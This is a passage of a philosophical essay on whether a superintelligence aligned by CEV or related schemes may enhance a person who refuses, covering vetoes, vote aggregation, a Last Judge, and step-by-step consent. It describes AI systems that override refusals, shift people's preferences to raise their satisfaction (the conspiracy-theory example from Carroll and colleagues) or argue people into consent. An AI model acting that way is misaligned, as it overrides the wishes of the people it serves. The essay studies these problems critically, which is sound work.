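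Ideally, each person would receive a justification that nobody could reasonably reject, a standard associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. This is weaker than a veto, because someone has to judge what is reasonable. A town full of people with implants might judge Ben's objections unreasonable.

When people can't reach an actual agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let an AI follow norms that people *would* agree to. This is sensible for filling gaps. If Ben and the clinic have agreed on everything except the time of his next check-up, an AI can guess a time they would both accept. But using the method to adopt a rule that Ben is rejecting brings back the problem of hypothetical consent. Enoch is especially firm about this in politics. A dictatorship whose laws fitted everyone's deep commitments would have something in its favour, but people would still have no say in how they lived.

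### The costs of a veto

If a present refusal is a veto, a refusal based on a mistake, like Ana's, is binding for as long as she maintains it. The loss is modest if she refuses a faster memory, but far greater if she refuses an anti-ageing treatment and dies because of a false belief that an AI could have ignored. English law lets patients who are able to decide make binding refusals despite the same risk. A defender of the veto has to accept such losses too, or say openly which are large enough to justify an exception.

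The veto also lasts only while the person wants it. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who is sincerely committed to her faith but gives in when she faces death and asks for the transfusion. He thinks doctors clearly should give it to her. So if Ben said yes on a bad day, after a younger colleague had solved his problem in an afternoon, a rule that gave him the last say would allow the implant. Designers could ask him to confirm his decision a month later, a delay that would be cruel to a dying patient but would do Ben little harm.

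If the veto covered enhancements but not treatments, Ana could refuse immunity to tuberculosis, which goes beyond ordinary health, but not surgery for an illness. The limit would also be easy to evade. Once most people had implants, an AI could classify an ordinary memory as a disorder and the implant as its cure. It would be safer to let people refuse any change to their bodies or minds, whatever its purpose. But a conversation also changes the brain, and few people would want an AI to need permission before every sentence, so designers would still have to distinguish offering someone reasons from altering them by other means.

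Even the body is hard to separate from its surroundings, because people share air and water. Suppose an AI could add a compound to the town's air that made everyone think faster. This seems much like giving Ben an implant, so his veto should cover it. Now suppose the AI could instead remove a pollutant that was slowing everyone's thinking. Ben's mind would change just as much, but it would only return to its healthy state. It seems unreasonable to let him force his neighbours to breathe dirty air, so here his veto might entitle him only to an exemption.

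Ben's refusal may also affect other people. If unaided surgeons lost more patients than surgeons with implants, a hospital could fairly stop Ben from operating. That would restrict what he does to others without changing him, so his veto wouldn't forbid it. Infectious disease is a harder case. If Ben refused a genetic change that would stop him from spreading a disease, an AI that respected his veto might have to keep him away from vulnerable people, possibly for years. And if every employer and hospital shut out people without implants, Ben would keep his veto, but using it would harm him badly. A veto over one's own body also doesn't settle whether parents, or anyone else, may refuse for a child.

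Finally, the designers would have to write the veto into the AI, which means defining a refusal, deciding who is able to make one, and drawing all the boundaries above. Yudkowsky's objection to built-in rights, that programmers would get some of them wrong, applies here too. If the designers made the veto impossible to change, their mistakes could last forever. But if they let extrapolated humanity remove it, it would protect Ben only as long as the others agreed.

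Still, Yudkowsky's rules for programmers suggest a partial answer. He lets them stop an AI before it is irrevocably in motion, but not direct it towards an outcome they prefer: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A veto over one's own body is rather like an off switch that works for one person. It doesn't direct the AI towards a particular future, and anyone who dislikes it can lift it by saying yes to enhancement.

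Wrongly leaving out a veto is also usually harder to correct than wrongly including one. If designers include a veto that people turn out not to need, most people can correct the mistake themselves, although someone who has died after refusing an anti-ageing treatment can't. If designers wrongly leave it out, Ben may wake up with an implant he refused and no longer object to it.

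## What happens to one refuser when the target is all of humanity?

CEV doesn't give Ben a veto. It is based on what all of humanity would want, and Ben is one of about eight billion people. So even if his own idealized self wanted him left alone, everyone else's idealized selves might want him to have the implant.

### How wishes add up

Ben has some protection, because Yudkowsky doesn't want CEV to be a simple majority vote. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a muddled one held by 60%.

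He gives no formula, but a toy version with invented numbers shows how it could work. Multiply the percentage of people who hold a wish by its strength and its clarity:

| Wish | Percentage | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhance everyone (muddled) | 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Leave refusers alone | 10 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| Enhance everyone (clear) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 |

The minority beats the muddled majority by 50 to 30. But CEV counts people's wishes only after extrapolating what they would want with more knowledge and thought, which should make many wishes clearer. Once the majority is no longer muddled, it wins by 60 to 50. Extrapolation may also lead some of the minority to drop their objections.

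Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to block a shared wish than to create one. If the majority needed twice the minority's weight, for example, 60 would not be enough. But he soon made this rule optional, so Ben can't rely on it.

Ben can't block anything by himself. To balance even the muddled 60% in the table, his wish would have to be about 2.4 billion times as strong as one of theirs. He needs allies, such as other refusers or people with implants who think nobody should get one without asking for it.

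The AI might not model Ben in any detail. Yudkowsky explains that it is trying to extrapolate a population rather than any one individual. It might conclude, with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something, and he thinks that might be enough to act on. Ben could be among the remaining fifth, and the AI might never consider his particular reasons for refusing.

Yudkowsky also considers what would happen if most people turned out to be selfish when extrapolated. A selfish bloc of 80% of humanity might vote to take away the other 20%'s say, or to make sure that they grew up selfish too. He calls this "a real possibility" and refuses to adjust the first program to exclude it. A majority that could change other people's characters could presumably also speed up Ben's mind.

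### Why not start with individuals?

An AI could instead follow each person's extrapolated volition separately, which would free Ben from the majority. Yudkowsky thinks this might make sense as a final arrangement, but he rejects it as a starting point. His argument is roughly this:

1. The programmers have to decide how people's separate volitions interact, and who counts as an individual.
2. They will probably get some of this wrong.
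3. If the AI starts with a collective decision, humanity can correct the mistakes, and can also choose to let individuals decide for themselves.
4. If it starts with separate individuals, nobody has the power to rewrite the shared rules, so the mistakes last forever.

He calls the change from collective to individual "a one-way hatch". A collective could later decide to give chimpanzees a say, for example, but an individual arrangement would be stuck with the programmers' list of who counts.

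This is a good argument about shared rules, but Ben needs only a rule against altering the minds of people who refuse, not a world run by separate individuals. That rule would leave nearly everything else to the collective. A refusal is also easier to reverse than an implant, so in his case the one-way argument is a reason to start with the individual.

Yudkowsky's best case against starting with individuals is about infants. A six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult human, because that expectation comes from genes and parents and isn't in the infant's mind. If an AI extrapolated the infant alone, it might turn the infant into a strange super-infant. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might also lack the complexity to want what the rest of us would call rescue. Yudkowsky suspects that 95% of extrapolated people would want infants to grow into humans first, and those people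 would have no say under an individual arrangement. He admits that a future civilization might side with the super-infants.

Unlike an infant, who has no opinion about growing up, Ben has considered the offer and refused it. Yudkowsky also worries about an AI that pushes infants off the course they are already on. Ben's present course is to stay unenhanced, so the same worry counts against giving him the implant. Still, a majority with vast minds might class him with the infants.

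Christian Rovner, an early reader whose questions Yudkowsky answers in the essay, was uncomfortable with this. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner believed in inalienable rights, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. But an AI can learn about such a right only from the people who believe in it, and they may be a minority. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves," which is all Ben asks for.

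Yudkowsky objected that this would build an individual arrangement into the AI from the start. Rovner said his libertarianism meant not imposing one's will on others, and Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose his libertarianism on humankind.

The reply is clever, but it treats two very different impositions as alike. If programmers impose a rule that nobody may alter Ben's mind without his consent, other people lose only the power to change somebody else, whereas Ben loses the mind he wanted to keep if the majority imposes the implant. Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting point that allows coercion. He allows it anyway because he isn't sure libertarianism is correct, and because a collective can still choose it later.

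He also guesses that whatever replaces the first program will include a bill of rights, perhaps one that nobody can repeal. People will then say that those rights should never have depended on a vote. Ben would be safe if the bill included a right to refuse enhancement, but he wouldn't know whether it did until after the vote.

### A judge who can only say yes or no

Yudkowsky's main answer to Rovner's worry is the Last Judge, a person chosen for being tolerant and broad-minded, who looks at the predicted outcome before the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion. The judge can only answer yes or no, and the AI goes ahead only if the answer is yes. The judge can't edit the outcome, because Yudkowsky thinks that would amount to taking over the world.

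Suppose the predicted future has no disease, poverty or war, and everyone in it has a faster mind, including a few million people who refused one. The judge can't reject the faster minds and keep the rest. Rejecting the whole future would leave billions of people with their present diseases, so many judges would probably accept it. A Last Judge protects much better against an outcome that nearly everyone would hate than against one that is terrible for only a few.

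Thomas Cederborg studies what would happen if builders succeeded in giving a superintelligence a particular goal. His *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023) describes further problems with such a judge. If the judge is an extrapolated person and the extrapolation goes wrong, the judge might approve a future that the original person would find horrifying. A team might also disable a judge who kept saying no if it feared that a rival was about to launch a worse AI.

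Cederborg adds that a judge could even make things worse for someone with no special connection to the judge. By catching technical faults, the judge could help the builders succeed, which is bad for Ben if the resulting AI aims to change him.

### A parliament and a lottery

Arbital suggests a different way to combine people, using the parliamentary model that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Cederborg explains the version for humanity in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). Each person has an extrapolated delegate, and the delegates bargain and then vote on what the AI should do. While they bargain, they must act as if a lottery will settle the vote, so that a plan with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, although the AI never holds the lottery.

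Pretending that any vote might win gives large groups a reason to bargain with small ones. If the delegates can't agree, each expects one randomly chosen person to get their way, which Yudkowsky calls a random-dictator baseline.

A parliament helps people who care intensely about one thing, because they can use all their influence on it. Arbital's example is that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to protect them, since most people wouldn't gain much from hurting them. Ben's delegate could give up his say on everything else in return for Ben being left alone. That might work if others hardly cared about Ben's mind. But if eight billion delegates each used a millionth of their influence to get Ben enhanced, their combined influence would be 8,000 times that of Ben's delegate.

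Cederborg's thought experiment shows that the lottery also gives power to people who want to hurt others. In it, a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless they get a better offer. Everyone else's delegates must treat those votes as having a real chance of winning, so they agree to vote with the fanatics for a lesser punishment.

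The "lesser" option can still be extreme. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tortures those minds. The delegates would still accept this if the AI could think of something far worse.

Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. He imagines that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0 and the other 99% would choose heaven for all, an ordinary person's expected result from the lottery is

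0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Ordinary people would therefore prefer getting nothing to entering the lottery, and the 1% can demand all the resources in return for not doing harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to use the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably notice such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

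The same bargaining could lead to compulsory enhancement. Suppose a small sect wants to torture people who refuse implants, but would settle for fitting the implants by force. Even a delegate who represented Ben perfectly might then vote for the forced implant, having concluded that it was the best deal available.

### Filtering wishes about Ben

Cederborg traces the problem to the way the AI adopts other people's preferences about a person, whom he calls Steve (not the Steve whom Fred wants to kill). Steve has one voice among billions in deciding what the AI will want for him. Under Cederborg's proposed repair, the AI would take account of a preference about Steve only if it counts as concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI doing so. Everyone else would get the same protection. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics meets neither condition, so it would no longer work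 as a threat.

The repair is much less effective against people who mean well. The table compares the repair with a stricter rule, under which the AI ignores any preference about Ben unless he approves of counting it.

| What other people want | Cederborg's rule | Approval always required |
|---|---|---|
| To punish Ben for refusing | Ignored | Ignored |
| To enhance Ben because slow people are tiresome | Ignored | Ignored |
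| To enhance Ben for his own good | Counted | Ignored |
| To leave Ben as he is because he prefers it | Counted | Counted |

If a majority sincerely believes that Ben would be better off with a faster mind, its wish to give him one counts as concern for his well-being, whether or not he approves. The AI would still have to weigh that wish against others, but the rule gives it no reason to leave him alone. The rule may even make his position worse, because it discards every hostile reason for changing him and leaves only the kind ones, which people are less likely to question.

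Requiring approval would stop this if the AI asks the actual Ben. Cederborg's wording is that Steve "would approve", and an AI could instead ask an idealized Ben who likes implants. The rule would also have to cover general wishes. "Every mind should be fast" doesn't mention Ben, but it can change him as much as a wish that names him. The AI would have to treat it as a separate wish about each person and drop the ones about people who refuse.

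The stricter rule also reintroduces the problem of Yudkowsky's infants, who can't approve of their parents' wish for them to grow up. Designers would need an exception for people who can't decide for themselves, and would then have to prevent a highly enhanced majority from applying it to Ben.

A filter of this kind shapes the AI's goals, rather than restricting its actions as a side constraint would. Cederborg thinks getting the goals right matters more, because a clever AI that wants to hurt Steve will find a way around any rule people write. An AI that wanted to enhance Ben for his own good could be just as resourceful. If a rule stopped it from operating on him, it might arrange his job and friendships so that he could hardly manage without the implant.

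### Other ways to combine people

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that the problem affects any AI that does what a group wants. For instance, removing the lottery from the parliament lets a united majority of 51% do whatever it likes to everyone else. Even a majority that would only mildly prefer Ben to be faster has no reason to compromise with him if it gives up nothing by getting its way.

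Adding up everyone's preferences on a common scale can have the opposite fault. One method rescales each person's scores for all the possible outcomes so that they vary by the same amount. Suppose there are 10²¹ outcomes. An ordinary person finds half of them good and half bad, so after rescaling, the gap between good and bad is 2. A single-minded person accepts exactly one outcome and finds all the others equally bad, so that outcome scores about √10²¹, or 32 billion, more than the rest. This person can outvote about 16 billion ordinary people, so Ben gets an implant if the one acceptable outcome includes an implant in every head.

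Another proposal would let the delegates choose only actions that make nobody worse off than they would be without a superintelligence. Ben could then object to the implant, but Cederborg points out that among billions of people, someone will object to anything the AI does. For example, a person might sincerely believe that having an AI in charge that doesn't punish heretics is worse than having no AI at all. The heretics would object to being punished, so the delegates would have no action left to choose.

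A commenter on the post suggests ignoring any preference for other people to suffer. This filter would ignore a wish for a man called Dave to be miserable but still count a wish for him to stop cracking his knuckles. It has the same gap as Cederborg's own rule, since people can want to change Dave, or Ben, without wanting either to suffer.

In Cederborg's clearest example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, while everyone else wants the AI to change him. They all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any views about autonomy. Cederborg argues that an AI that does what the group wants must change Dave, so it can't also give people a real say over preferences about themselves, which would require leaving him alone.

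A defender of CEV could reply that real people care about autonomy and that CEV would count this. That is true, but Dave would then be safe only because other people happened to value autonomy.

In this example Cederborg makes no exception for people who want to change Dave for his own good, so the principle protects Ben better than the 2023 rule does. But he asks only for "meaningful influence" and doesn't say how much that is.

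### A world for each person

If the trouble comes from combining people, an AI could try to keep them apart. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) suggests giving each person a world of their own, based on their extrapolated volition, and an AI called an Advocate to represent them. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, such as bans on unwanted torture and on using one's world as a weapon. In the discussion that followed, Roko also suggested letting people prevent those in other worlds from knowing about them.

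Ben could spend centuries on hard problems in a world like this, with no majority to interfere. But his Advocate would represent his extrapolated volition, so if his idealized self thought the actual Ben needed an implant, a separate world wouldn't protect him.

Ben may not want to live alone, either. The proposal lets people pool their resources and share a world, but the others have to want to share it with him. If his friends all have implants, they may find his conversation slow and prefer one another's company. One commenter doubts that anyone would spend long with ordinary humans when they could have companions made to order. Ben could also have companions made who love slow work as much as he does, but he would still miss his friends. He might accept the implant simply to keep them, even though nobody had forced him to.

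Chloe might do better, because the members of her church could pool their resources and live together without implants. If she also wanted to stay near a sister who had an implant, her sister would have to agree.

People in separate worlds can also still care about how others live. Roko expects them to haggle over what rights they have in one another's worlds, but admits to having no fully satisfactory answer. One idea is that anyone could stop a computation in somebody else's world by giving up resources equal to those it uses, and both sets would then be destroyed. Because both sides would lose, Roko expects them to negotiate instead.

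Cederborg replies that this gives power to people with simple tastes. If ten people each need only a tenth of their share, they have nine shares left over, enough to shut down nine other people's worlds. They could threaten someone "for refusing to modify the way that she lives her life". Roko would ban threats that people don't mean to carry out, but these ten would be happy to carry theirs out. If they were enhancement enthusiasts who couldn't stand the thought of unenhanced minds, Ben might have to choose between getting the implant and losing his world.

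## Can small steps, each agreed to, lead to an enhancement the person refused?

Ben could end up with a very fast mind even if nobody threatened or outvoted him. If the clinic offered him a slightly better memory, he might accept it, and a year later he might accept a little more. After enough upgrades he would have the mind he once refused, and he would have agreed to every change.

In these steps, Ben himself changes and consents. An AI can also simulate such steps. It predicts a slightly different Ben, works out how that Ben would like to be different, and predicts the Ben who would result. Arbital's account allows such chains because it gives extrapolated people more "self-modification ability". In a simulated chain, the AI only predicts consent, and Ben never gives it. The simulation also does him no harm unless the AI acts on the result.

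### Gandhi, Armstrong and the self-torturer

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, but he accepts the same sum for a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. On reflection, he might be willing to take five of these pills. But after five, he has only 95% of his original reluctance and minds losing more of it a little less. If at each stage he is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, he keeps taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

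Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the idea to CEV in *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013). His steps are simulated. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic, so Armstrong 2 cares perfectly about all humans and somewhat more about animals. Armstrong 3 extends equal concern to all sentient creatures. The boundary of sentience is unclear, so Armstrong 4 includes all living things. The boundary of life is unclear too, so Armstrong 5 values everything worthwhile, and Armstrong 6 values everything. Armstrong 7 notices that animals kill one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to end all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

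Armstrong thinks such a drift is possible but not inevitable. He writes that he might trust the person he wants to be to act well, but "you can't trust them to want to be the right person". He gives Armstrong 7's values no credit for having grown out of his own, since torture could also make him accept any values. One reader replies that Armstrong 5 reasons in a circle, because "worthwhile" just means "valuable", and that a more intelligent successor should notice. That may prevent the drift in this particular chain. The example of Gandhi's pills is harder to dismiss, because each Gandhi takes a bargain that is good by his own standards, without having to reason badly.

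The philosopher Warren Quinn described a different kind of slope in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he is offered $10,000 to move up one setting, but he may never go back. Each move seems worth making. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly return it all to be at 0 again.

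The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that the preferences of Quinn's self-torturer are stable but form a loop. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. By his own standards he has made a mistake, and he regrets it. Alexander's murderous Gandhi has no such regret, because the pills removed the attitude that would have produced it. An AI that checked for regret would therefore detect the problem in Quinn's case but not in Alexander's.

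### Twenty upgrades

In this invented example, a hard problem takes Ben 160 hours, about a working month. The clinic offers a series of upgrades, each of which cuts his current time by 17%. Ben wants less drudgery but also wants to keep the struggle, so he accepts an upgrade only if it leaves him at least 80% of the hours he is used to. After each upgrade, he gets used to the new hours and applies the same rule to them.

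| Upgrades so far | Hours per problem | Fewest hours this Ben would accept next | Acceptable to the first Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 128 | Yes |
| 1 | 133 | 106 | Yes |
| 2 | 110 | 88 | No |
| 5 | 63 | 50 | No |
| 10 | 25 | 20 | No |
| 20 | 3.9 | 3.1 | No |

After twenty upgrades, a month's work takes an afternoon (160 × 0.83²⁰ ≈ 3.9 hours), an outcome the first Ben refused outright. If his limit had stayed at 128 hours, he would have turned down the second upgrade. He reaches the twentieth only because each upgrade moves his limit.

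Ben notices every step, so his case is Alexander's slope, not Quinn's. It would be Quinn's if Ben had a fixed but vague wish to keep "most of" the struggle and each upgrade saved him a few minutes. No single upgrade would then seem to matter, but he would dislike their combined effect.

Ben's limit could move even if the upgrades don't alter his values directly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often value an option more once they have chosen it, mainly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. People also persist with failing plans they have already invested in. So accepting the first upgrade could make the second more attractive, even if the device only sped up his memory. Ben's firm views may protect him from this better than a vague unease would.

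### Do twenty consents add up to one?

If Ben understood each upgrade, was able to decide, and could have stopped at any step, the best argument that he consented to the whole series starts from Enoch's idea of sovereignty, or having the last say. On this view, the last say about an upgrade belongs to Ben as he is when the clinic offers it. If the clinic refused him his twentieth upgrade because of what he thought years earlier, it would be overriding his present choice in favour of a past one.

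Objecting that the steps changed the chooser isn't enough either, because ordinary life also changes people. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents care more about novelty and their peers' approval, while older people give more weight to emotionally meaningful relationships. Schools deliberately try to change what children value. A student who takes twenty courses may come to want a career that would have appalled her at the start, but nobody thinks this makes her enrolments invalid.

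The best argument on the other side is that only one Ben considered the whole change, and he said no. The others were each asked only about the next step. If a surgeon divided an operation that a patient had refused into twenty small procedures, and mentioned only the next one each time, we would think the surgeon had evaded the refusal. Education is different because it usually has no single planner who knows where it will lead. A superintelligence, however, might know before the first upgrade that Ben would take all twenty.

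Ben needs to hear that prediction, just as a patient deciding about a drug should hear that most people who start it go on to higher doses. If the AI keeps it from him, his first consent covers less than it seems to, and the later ones come from people whom that consent helped to create. If the AI tells him and he goes ahead, I see no good reason to say that someone imposed the final mind on him. Even then, his twenty consents would only make the upgrades permissible, not show that the first Ben was wrong to refuse, since Gandhi's pills also produce agreement at every step.

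### Which self should the AI serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. The standard model of an AI's decisions has states of the world, actions, and a single reward function that scores what happens. The paper adds "cognitive states" (θ), which include whatever affects a person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one θ to another. If no plan is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach, the case is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which reward functions count.

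In one example, an AI can either leave a man called Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates each period of being left alone at 10 points and each period of exposure at −100. Once he believes the theories, he rates being left alone at −100 and exposure at 100. Over three periods, leaving him alone totals 30 points, while exposing him totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, as he rates it at the time, will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

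Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible selves and cannot return from the second to the first. An AI with this goal will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the second self's long-run average satisfaction can exceed the best that the first could have. A permanent implant that left Ben more satisfied would be such a case.

Such an AI can even act against the wishes of every self. Suppose the first self scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the second scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer to be left alone. But the AI goes on influencing the person because this keeps him in the second state, where being influenced scores 20, higher than the 5 the first self gives to being left alone.

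Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals, and find a fault in each:

| What the AI tries to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfy each self in its own moment | It makes people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfy the final self | Earlier selves have no protection from influence |
| Satisfy the first self | It locks in old preferences or makes later selves miserable |
| Satisfy the selves the person would have become without the AI | It can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them |
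| Satisfy each self, but leave its development as it would have been without the AI | It may do almost nothing |
| Consider only the next moment | It can still influence people, as clickbait does |
| Satisfy one privileged self, as in CEV | Someone must choose that self, and the AI may move the real person away from it |
| Act only where every reachable self prefers this to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

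Serving the preferences a person had before they changed can be a mistake. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he hates it once he becomes one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

An AI could also serve a person's present self and make a new plan as that self changes. This protects Bob, because his present self rejects the whole conversion, but it wouldn't protect Ben from twenty small upgrades. The AI would plan as if it would keep following the first Ben's wishes, give him the one upgrade he wants, and then serve a slightly different Ben.

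We can't tell from the mathematics alone which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues keep Bob's numbers but change the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energized she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of the trainer but not of the conspiracy theories, although the two cases are formally identical. Similarly, Ben's upgrades and a student's courses might produce the same table of scores. Carroll and colleagues' model also can't directly score a change from one self to another, so it can't easily express Ben's objection to *how* he came to love speed.

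More recent papers are mostly about which changes an AI should allow or encourage. Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate an AI's influence on the whole course of a person's preferences so that, among other things, the person endorses any changes on reflection and isn't manipulated into them. Requiring only reflective endorsement wouldn't have stopped Gandhi. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should take account of some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, and that telling the two kinds apart requires knowing what caused the changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the opposite danger, that widely used systems with fixed targets could keep people holding values they would otherwise have outgrown.

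### Testing the safeguards

The AI could show Ben the endpoint before he starts. This works especially well when the steps are simulated, because he can reject the result before anything happens to him. Armstrong says he would respond to Armstrong 7 by changing the path, though he doesn't know which step to drop. A commenter on his post imagines the AI asking which step was the first wrong one. The person isn't smart enough to say, so he asks for a little more intelligence. The AI then asks which upgrades are safe.

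Other commenters think the first self shouldn't judge a conclusion before following the arguments for it. One compares Armstrong to an eighteenth-century man who rejects an argument for the rights of black people because it would also support rights for women. This objection is serious when the conclusion is about how to treat others, but weaker when Ben is deciding about his own mind, since a mistake would mostly harm him.

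When the steps are actually taken, seeing the endpoint isn't enough to keep a person from reaching it. Quinn's self-torturer is allowed to try out the settings every week, including the worst, and he still has a reason to move up one more.

Checking each step against the first self would stop Ben after one upgrade. A commenter suggests a looser version that caps the number of steps at two or three, after which a person could raise or lower the cap. Three steps would take Ben to about 91 hours. Both versions can prevent growth as well as drift. Another commenter imagines children who foresee caring more about work than play and set out to solve "the problem of growing up". If an idealized Ben has no authority to command the actual one, it is hard to see why a former Ben should. The check seems better suited to limiting what the AI proposes. The AI could decline to promote a series of upgrades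 that the first Ben would reject, without refusing a later Ben who asks for one unprompted.

Reversal would solve most of Quinn's problem, because the man in pain wants to go back. It would do little for Gandhi, who by the end no longer wants to be peaceful. Pauses for reflection have the same weakness, because the changed person does the reflecting. It would be better to switch off Ben's upgrades for a month and ask him again at his old speed. He would still remember being fast, so his old tastes might not return, but the person answering would at least be much like the man who refused.

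Alexander's remedy is to set a stopping point in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The 95% Gandhi will want to move the stopping point to 90%, so the commitment has to bind him even after he changes his mind. An AI could enforce a stopping point for Ben, but it would then have to refuse him something he wants. Carroll and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later orders it to help her buy some.

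Ben may also never set a stopping point. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that solutions based on plans can't explain what goes wrong when Quinn's man reaches 1,000 without having made one. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects*, locate the mistake in the whole pattern of choices. Writing a good book takes many hours of typing, but no particular hour is essential, so a writer can fail by taking too many breaks even if no single decision to take one was irrational. White thinks this account gives the man too little guidance about when to stop, and proposes that he follow a plan that would have been reasonable to make at the outset. That works for someone whose standards stay the same, but Ben's change, so the AI would have to decide whether the plan should be reasonable to the first Ben or to the present one. And since Ben never made the plan, holding him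 to it has the same weakness as relying on consent he never gave.

A stopping point that Ben chooses himself avoids that objection, and it can be a pause rather than a ban. He could agree at the start that after the fifth upgrade the clinic will wait a year, switch everything off for a month, and go further only if he still says yes. If Ben later wanted the sixth upgrade, he would find this annoying, but he would lose only some time.

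## May a superintelligence argue a refuser into accepting?

The clinic's upgrades changed what Ben wanted by changing his brain. An AI could try to get the same result by talking to him. If it convinced him, he would ask for the implant, and nobody would have to weigh what he would want on reflection against his present refusal. Even an AI that treated his refusal as a veto could do this, because the veto ends when he says yes. Whether it would be respecting Ben or only working around his refusal depends on how it argues and how hard its arguments are to resist.

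### Reasons to argue

In 1995 the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who has also defended enhancement, argued that doctors should decide what they think is best for a patient, make the case for it, and then accept the patient's answer. *Paternalistic persuasion* (Fleisje, 2023) quotes him as saying that a doctor should be not merely "a fact-provider but also an argument-provider". A patient may be wrong about the facts or about what is worth having, and a doctor who only lists the options may never find out.

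The case for arguing is strongest with people like Ana. Fleisje describes a very similar case among consultations that researchers filmed at a Norwegian hospital. A woman with bowel cancer had to choose between two equally effective drugs. She rejected one because an earlier doctor had told her it could cause incapacitating numbness. Her new doctor explained how to avoid severe numbness, and why the other drug's side effects could be dangerous for someone with her history. The woman changed her mind and said she now had fuller information. If an AI knew that the implant didn't cause dementia and never told Ana, it would be treating her worse than this doctor treated her patient.

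Arguing with someone can also be a form of respect when nobody has a fact wrong. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, a dissertation about moral disagreement, Galley (2026) starts from the premise that giving people reasons to change their minds is an essential way of recognizing their rational agency. If an AI never questioned Chloe's ban on implants because it predicted that the conversation would upset her, she might reasonably feel that it was managing her.

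### Giving in

Fleisje uses "convincing" for getting patients to want a treatment and "persuading" for getting them to consent without wanting it. Most writers call both persuasion. Another patient in the recordings needed a kidney stone operation and wanted a general anaesthetic, because he dreaded the needle for a spinal block and didn't want to be awake. The doctor asked about his fears and gave him several good reasons to have the spinal block, but he still preferred the general anaesthetic. She said the spinal block was worth trying. When he asked about the general anaesthetic again, she told him it would stop his breathing, which was "actually scary in itself". He hesitantly agreed to the spinal block.

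Each of the doctor's arguments may have been sound, but the patient seems to have agreed mainly because she kept going. Fleisje calls this paternalism, since the doctor refused to let his preference decide, but doesn't think it is always wrong. She also admits that the line is blurry and that a doctor can't be certain which kind of yes a patient has given. A superintelligence might be able to tell, and if it could see that Ben had agreed only to end the conversation, it should treat his answer as a no, much as English judges may set aside a decision that resulted from someone else's pressure.

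Arguments can be paternalistic even if they convince. As Fleisje explains, *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (Tsai 2014) sets three conditions for this. The person offering reasons acts from concern for the other person and distrust of their judgment, conveys that they can't find or weigh the reasons alone, and takes away a chance for them to do so. An AI that began arguing as soon as Ben said no, before he had thought about the offer for himself, could meet all three.

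Fleisje doubts that this analysis suits doctors, because they know more than their patients, who often need help with the reasoning. A superintelligence could say the same with more justification. That is a good defence of telling Ana about dementia, but a weaker one of telling Ben what a month of struggle is worth, because the AI doesn't have better data on that than he does.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai, agrees that reasoning with someone can be disrespectful but, unlike Tsai, holds that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On this account, Ben could end the argument by saying that he doesn't want to have it, even if the AI's motives were kind and trusting.

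### A CEV that keeps quiet

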